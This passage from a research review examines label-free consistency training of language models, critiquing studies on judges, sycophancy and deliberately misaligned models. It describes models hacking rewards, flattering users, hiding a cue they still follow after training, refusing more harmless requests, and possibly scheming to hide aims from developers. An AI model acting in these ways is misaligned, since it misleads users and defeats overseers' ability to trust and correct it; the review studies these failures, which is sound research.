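A model can also rank responses consistently but wrongly. With CREAM, successive versions of Llama-3 agreed on 73% of pairs after the first round and 92% after the second, yet the model's accuracy at picking the better response stayed at or below 70%. A constant bias, such as a preference for long replies, would produce perfect consistency. The main tests also have known answers, so they provide little evidence about preferences, for which the paper relies on head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4o.

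A model's judgements can be biased even when every candidate response is its own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models grading against a fixed list of criteria still favoured their own outputs, especially ones they recognised as theirs. On two of the tests, this bias grew with the length of the response, so it would favour the longer of two responses from the same model. Any part of the bias that was equal for both responses would cancel out.

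### Training the judge on its own verdicts

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, train a judge instead of an assistant. Their reward model reads a request and two replies, writes a critique, and says which reply is better. It does this eight times for each pair. To choose the pseudo-label $\hat y$, the method adds the average of the current verdicts to the average of the labels it gave the same pair earlier in training:

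$$\hat y = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} y_j + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{\hat y' \in \mathcal{E}} \hat y'\right)$$

Each verdict $y_j$ is −1 for the first reply and +1 for the second, $K$ is 8, and $\mathcal{E}$ holds the earlier labels. If five of the eight verdicts favour the first reply, their average is −0.25. If two of three earlier labels favoured the second reply, their average is +0.33. The sum is positive, so the label favours the second reply. When the judge drifts, its new verdicts must outweigh its earlier labels to change the result, much as the slow teacher in Co-rewarding limits how fast the student changes. Verdicts that match the label and whose critiques resemble the others earn a small extra reward.

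The researchers compared this with reinforcement learning on the same kind of data with human labels. The scores are averages over five tests of reward models.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 71.7% |
| Human labels | 69.8% | 72.5% |
| Votes with memory | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| Votes with memory and critique reward (ConsistRM) | 71.0% | 73.5% |

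ConsistRM outperformed training on human labels on both models, but the human-label run had no critique reward. In the fairer comparison, without that reward, ConsistRM's labels with memory did slightly better than human labels on one model and slightly worse on the other. That is still a good result for a judge trained without human labels.

Agreement between the model's labels and the human labels also rose, from 80% to 91.5% over 320 steps, the opposite of the decline seen with majority votes on hard mathematics. Given the paper's batch size and number of passes, though, step 320 is less than halfway through training.

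The claim that the method needs no human annotation is also too strong. Before training, Liang and colleagues removed every pair on which all eight verdicts matched the human label. This filter requires a human label for every pair, although it doesn't tell the model which reply is better and probably makes the task harder by removing easy cases. A developer without labels could instead drop all the unanimous pairs, including those on which the model was unanimously wrong, but nobody has shown how the method would perform with that filter.

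### Agreement between writing and judging

A self-rewarding loop assumes that a model applies the same standard of "good" when it writes as when it judges. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested that assumption on ten leading models and 491 concepts. They had each model produce something with a given property, then asked the same model whether the output had that property. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answered the new question. Many models failed this test, and consistency varied widely between models and between tests.

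They then compared consistency with reliability in medicine, using a set of mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for their accuracy on medical exam questions.

The pattern held only between models. Within a single model, differences in consistency across medical concepts did not help predict where it would go wrong. The finding therefore rests on differences among ten models, and it weakened considerably without one of the twelve tests, which checks whether a model endorses a right answer that it has supported with incomplete reasoning. A general tendency to say yes could make a model look consistent and also lead it to approve incomplete medical advice, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't separated that tendency from real consistency. They also didn't train any model to be more consistent.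 The results still support the narrower conclusion that a model's approval of its own work is poor evidence that the work is safe.

Anyone testing a judge should therefore measure separately how well its repeated scores agree with each other and how well they agree with independent human ratings. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) makes both comparisons for 300 responses to 100 questions.

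### Shared standards and particular preferences

"Human preferences" can mean the shared standard of what most people would call a good reply, or what a particular person or group wants. Pretraining gives a model a great deal of evidence about the shared standard, and ICM's results on Alpaca and with Claude fit the view that a model can apply it with little or no labelling. But Ouyang and colleagues' contractors often disagreed with one another, so even a perfect model of the majority would often be wrong about an individual.

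Groups fall in between, because people write about them too. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) ran ICM separately for each persona, so that each set of labels had to cohere as one group's views. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions, accuracy was 71.7% with ICM's labels in the prompt and 71.2% with gold labels. Equally accurate but less coherent labels did worse, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

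The average hides large differences between countries. Accuracy rose substantially for Turkey and Jordan, showed no significant gain for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil. One plausible reason is that the model represented some populations more accurately than others. The researchers could see where the method had failed because they had the real survey answers, but a developer with only the coherent labels would have had no warning that accuracy for Brazil would fall.

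The personas also show how little outside information may be enough. Naming a country selects which of many coherent sets of opinions the model produces, without teaching it those opinions. If a model had 1,000 candidate rules, ten labels could in principle pick out the right one, provided each label was correct and ruled out half of the remaining rules. Human labels would then select among concepts the model already has, which takes far fewer labels than teaching it a new one.

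That saving disappears when the preference isn't among the candidates. The reader who likes poems about the sun could state that preference in a sentence, and the model could probably apply it. Many preferences are harder to put into words, and people often discover them only by comparing examples, so someone still has to make those comparisons.

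## Effects on misaligned behaviour

Label-free training may start from a model that already behaves badly, for example by flattering users or cheating on tests. Experiments have found that making such a model more consistent sometimes removes the bad behaviour and sometimes entrenches it.

### Bad behaviour as inconsistency

Some failures are hard to see in a single response. *Position* gives the example of a model that assures one user that the flavouring MSG is safe and agrees with another that it is harmful. Either reply might seem acceptable on its own, but together they show that the model is following each user's opinion, which researchers call sycophancy.

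The paper scores a pair of prompts $x_1, x_2$ and responses $y_1, y_2$ with a rule:

$$\phi = \mathbb{1}\big[R(x_1,x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1,y_2)\big] - 1$$

The score is 0 if the responses obey the rule and −1 if they break it. For sycophancy, $R$ is true when the prompts ask the same question but reveal different opinions, and $S$ is true when the answers mean the same thing. For factual contradiction, $R$ is true when two statements contradict each other, and $S$ is true when the model's verdicts on them also contradict each other.

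Consistency training is attractive because nobody has to supply correct answers. But a model that told every user MSG was harmful would get a perfect score for consistency. *Position* acknowledges that a model could satisfy consistency rules by being uselessly cautious or by following a coherent but unsafe policy, and suggests combining the rules with ordinary training for helpfulness.

### Paired prompts in ordinary models

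Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses pairs of prompts. The clean prompt asks a question, and the wrapped prompt adds a misleading cue, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer. The original model $\pi_0$ answers the clean prompt, and fine-tuning teaches the model to give the same response $y$ to the wrapped one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{wrapped}}), \qquad y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

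Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, added activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal activations $h$ instead of its words:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\,\big\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_0(x_{\text{clean}})\big\rVert^2$$

The average covers every layer $\ell$ and every token $t$ in the ending that the two prompts share. The table shows how often five Google models resisted a user's wrong suggestion.

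| Model | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Without the cue, BCT changed accuracy on the same questions by less than two points. It also made Gemini much harder to trick into answering harmful requests, lowering the success rate on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. On one set of these, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

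Both methods train the model to copy whatever it does on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues warn that this could make a model consistently unsafe, and they kept only prompts on which the original behaviour was safe. That filter is a form of outside supervision, since someone or something has to judge what counts as safe.

An experiment with deliberately misaligned models supports this reading. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on harmful data under a system prompt that asked for the bad behaviour. The models then behaved well without that prompt and badly with it. Training them with BCT, using their good replies as targets, reduced the misbehaviour to nearly zero even with the prompt present. The researchers also tried three methods that match internal states. Two of these, both new, reduced sycophancy more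 than BCT did on average across five ordinary models, but all three made Gemma 3 27B respond with more apparent distress when a user kept rejecting its answers.

BCT can reduce sycophancy, but it may also teach the model to conceal what remains. It trains the model to reproduce a whole response that never mentions the cue, so the model may learn not to mention a cue it still follows. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that responses from Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the cue less often after BCT, even when it had changed the answer.

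Their alternative uses reinforcement learning to match how often the model picks the suggested answer with and without the cue:

$$r = -(p_{\text{wrapped}} - p_{\text{clean}})(T - p_{\text{wrapped}})$$

Here $T$ is 1 if a rollout picks that answer and 0 otherwise. If 40% of rollouts pick it with the cue and 5% without, a rollout that picks it gets a reward of −0.21 and any other gets +0.14. The rest of the response does not affect the reward. On kinds of cue not used in training, this method reduced sycophancy about as much as BCT for Llama and more for GPT-OSS, mostly without the concealment. It needed only 64 questions, but 256 rollouts for each.

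### Seven methods on misaligned models

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested models whose ordinary behaviour was bad. They fine-tuned 108 models, each to show one of four failures. For each failure, they started from five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using five random seeds each, and two 70-billion-parameter models, using one seed each.

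| Failure | Training that caused it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Examples of exploiting flawed scoring | 24 tasks with ways to cheat |
| Emergent misalignment, or broad misbehaviour after narrow training | Risky financial advice | 56 open-ended questions |
| Spurious correlation | Reviews in which "ambiance" went with good ratings | Reviews with the opposite pattern |
| Sycophancy | About 20 arithmetic problems on which the model confirmed a user's correct answer | Similar problems with a wrong user answer |

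They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Two were BCT and ACT. The other five had the misaligned model write responses to new prompts, then fine-tuned it on the results:

- **Self-confidence** keeps the most probable of three responses.
- **Diverse decoding** generates three responses in different ways and keeps the one that a separate ranking model prefers.
- **Multi-view consistency** keeps a response only if the model gives an equivalent answer in another format.
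- **Self-refinement** uses the model's revision of its own draft.
- **Self-rewarding** puts the model's score for its response in front of that response.

The next table gives the average change in percentage points for the smaller models. The last column also includes the 70-billion-parameter runs.

| Failure | Rate before | Five response-based methods | ACT | BCT | Runs in which it fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
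| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 | 63% |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 | 72% |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 | 25% |

Africa and Mani report 602 runs, but their detailed tables add up to 682, apparently because the total of 602 includes 80 runs for ACT and BCT combined, while the tables list 80 for each. They also give two sets of results for the effect of diverse decoding on reward hacking. In the main text, reward hacking fell in 74% of runs, with an average change of −21.5 points. A figure gives 80% instead, and the average is given elsewhere in the paper as −27.7 points. The first set appears, from the appendices, to include the 70-billion-parameter models. Reward hacking fell in 20 of 27 runs with those models included and in 20 of 25 without them.

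The five response-based methods therefore increased reward hacking in all ten runs on the larger models, by an average of 23 points. Those runs started from only two misaligned models, so they suggest that the problem may worsen with scale but don't reliably show by how much.

### How strong the evidence is

Nearly all of the average rise in sycophancy among the five smaller models came from one model, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. It became 19.8 points more sycophantic on average under the five response-based methods, while its instruction-tuned version changed by −0.2. The average rise over all five models was 4.2 points, so the other four averaged about 0.3.

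Africa and Mani conclude that RLHF protects a model against this effect. But the other three models also averaged close to zero, and at least two of them, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, appear to be base models without RLHF. The comparison between two versions of Llama is some evidence for the conclusion, but it isn't enough on its own.

Sycophancy fell in 25% of runs, but the other 75% include any runs in which it stayed the same, so it did not necessarily rise in all of them. The significance tests treat every run as independent, although several methods started from the same misaligned model.

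ACT and BCT had the largest effects, but they may also have damaged the models. After training with these methods, the models scored 28% and 26% respectively on MMLU, a four-option test on which guessing scores 25%. A model that scores this close to chance may stop hacking rewards because it can no longer do much. The capability figures are doubtful, though, because the same 482 runs of the other five methods average about 52% when grouped by method and 33% when grouped by model.

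Damage of this kind might also explain why ACT and BCT raised sycophancy here but lowered it for Irpan and colleagues. A model that could no longer do a calculation would also fail to correct a user who got it wrong. Africa and Mani instead say that their models were already sycophantic on clean prompts, so the training copied that behaviour, which would follow directly from how the methods work. But the clean prompt in their example only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so it contains no opinion to agree with.

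### When selecting responses makes a model worse

Africa and Mani analyse methods that generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. They prove that if a response's chance of being misaligned never falls as its score rises, these methods return misaligned responses at least as often as ordinary sampling does, and considering more candidates can only raise that rate. If the chance never rises with the score, the opposite holds.

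Suppose that half of a model's responses have a high score and half a low one. Of the high-scoring responses, 60% are sycophantic, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones, so the overall rate is 40%. Now draw two candidates and keep the one with the higher score. At least one is high-scoring three times out of four, so the new rate is

$$0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.50$$

With four candidates, the sycophancy rate is 57.5%. If the 60% and 20% rates are swapped, selecting between two candidates lowers the overall rate from 40% to 30%. If both groups are sycophantic 40% of the time, selection doesn't change the rate.

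The general proof follows the same steps. With $k$ candidates, the chance of selecting a misaligned response is the average of $\eta$ at the highest of the $k$ scores, and adding candidates never lowers the highest score. Africa and Mani state the result as "if and only if", but they prove only the "if" direction. Selection can also amplify misalignment when $\eta$ dips at middle scores and is high at the top scores.

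The measured $\eta$ was nearly flat. For reward hacking in the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama with diverse decoding, the misaligned share ranged only from 47% to 56% across ten score groups. Selection averages values from this curve, so between 47% and 56% of the selected responses must be misaligned, however many candidates there are. Most of the other curves also varied by less than ten percentage points, too little to explain the largest changes after training.

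In Llama 3.1 8B, reward hacking also fell when the methods had only one candidate, so something other than selection between candidates must have changed the model. Self-rewarding reduced reward hacking by 22.0 points with one candidate and by 7.3 with 16. Diverse decoding reduced it by 14.6 points with one candidate but increased it by 9.8 with two.

### Distribution shift

Africa and Mani attribute most of the effects to a shift in distribution, meaning that the responses used for training differ as a group from those the model would normally write. This cannot come from self-training alone. If a model trains on ordinary samples of its own output, the gradients cancel on average:

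$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

The shift must come from how the responses were produced. Most of the methods sampled at a reduced temperature or always took the most likely token, and both favour what the model already tends to write. So training on these responses can sharpen the model even without selection.

Greedy self-training served as a control. The model writes one response to each prompt, taking the most likely token at every step, and trains on all of these responses. Reward hacking fell in 70% of runs, by an average of 7.1 points, and emergent misalignment fell in 80%, though by only 0.8 points. Both results are similar to those of several consistency methods. Sycophancy changed by −0.7 points, compared with an average of about +4 for the five response-based methods.

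Africa and Mani infer that selection and scoring contribute to the rise in sycophancy. But selection is a poor explanation for the two largest average rises, from self-refinement (+7.8) and self-rewarding (+6.0), because neither method chose among candidates in the main experiment. Comparing multi-view consistency with greedy self-training isolates the effect of selection better. Both train on greedy responses, and the main difference is that multi-view consistency drops those that change with the format. On matched models, it raised sycophancy by 7.2 points relative to greedy self-training. This is direct evidence that filtering for agreement increases sycophancy, but the p-value was 0.042 in one of several tests, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

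Another experiment replaced half of the training responses with ones from a Llama model that had not been misaligned. With an 8-billion-parameter source, training reduced reward hacking by 39.0 points, compared with 19.5 without replacements. With a 70-billion-parameter source, the reduction was 2.4 points, compared with 24.9 without replacements. The two results without replacements differ by about five points, so that much of any difference may be noise. The appendix also gives a starting rate of 22.78%, which makes a 39-point fall impossible. The experiment suggests little more than that the source of the responses matters.

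### Why reward hacking and sycophancy differ

Reward hacking and sycophancy both started at about 77%, but one became more common and the other less common. Simple sharpening would have made both more common, because it increases any behaviour that starts above 50%.

Africa and Mani suggest that the difference comes from how stable each behaviour is. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed template of praise and agreement, whereas reward hacking took many forms, such as guessing the tests or repeating a question to inflate a count. To measure this, they compared how an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model responded to the same prompts, and found that the responses diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But the two failures were tested with different prompts, and even well-behaved models would probably vary less in their replies to short arithmetic problems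 than to open-ended tasks.

Training also changed behaviour that it was not meant to affect. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. An appendix calls this a safety improvement, but the main text and a figure caption correctly treat lower scores as safer. Some of the rise may be due to recovered ability, because StrongREJECT also gives low scores to vague or useless answers. BCT, which left models close to guessing on MMLU, had the lowest average score after training, at 0.015.

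Africa and Mani induced all of this misbehaviour on purpose, in some cases with very few examples. Misbehaviour that arises during normal training may be harder to remove. They did not test scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. They expect scheming to be coherent and therefore more likely to survive consistency training.

### What this implies for majority votes

Five of the seven methods train on responses written beforehand, and the other two, BCT and ACT, train the model to match its behaviour on a clean prompt. None takes a new vote after each update, as online majority-vote reinforcement learning does, so the effect sizes do not apply to that method.

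Because of how voting works, training on consistency could make a model more sycophantic. When a user suggests a wrong answer, all the rollouts that adopt it count as votes for the same answer. If 40% of rollouts adopt the suggestion and 35% are correct, the suggestion is the most likely winner, and if it wins, the update makes the model more sycophantic on that prompt. Wang and colleagues distinguish this kind of error from chance errors in a small group of rollouts, and a larger vote would fix only the chance errors.

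Ordinary mathematics problems contain no such suggestion, so training on them might not affect sycophancy. The closest test of this idea looked at compliance with harmful requests rather than sycophancy. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained five small instruction-tuned models with TTRL on AMC problems and measured how often they complied with three sets of harmful requests. The rate changed by six points or less in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and request set, and fell by 30 points in the other.

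Mixing harmful requests into the training problems usually made the models safer on similar requests. Compliance fell in 13 of 15 combinations, stayed the same in one and rose from 82% to 94% in the other. One model went from complying with 74% of requests to complying with none, which does not fit Khattar and colleagues' conclusion that TTRL reinforces whichever behaviour is dominant. The way the program counted votes probably explains this result. It used the last token of each response as the answer, and refusals tend to end alike while compliant responses end in many different ways. Refusals could therefore win the vote even when most responses complied.

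Adding 50 harmless instructions from UltraFeedback to the mathematics problems had the opposite effect, raising compliance with harmful requests in all five models by 2 to 16 points. The 3-billion-parameter Llama also scored only 16.9% on AMC, compared with 31.5% after training on mathematics alone. A training loop that kept using its users' requests would include many such instructions.
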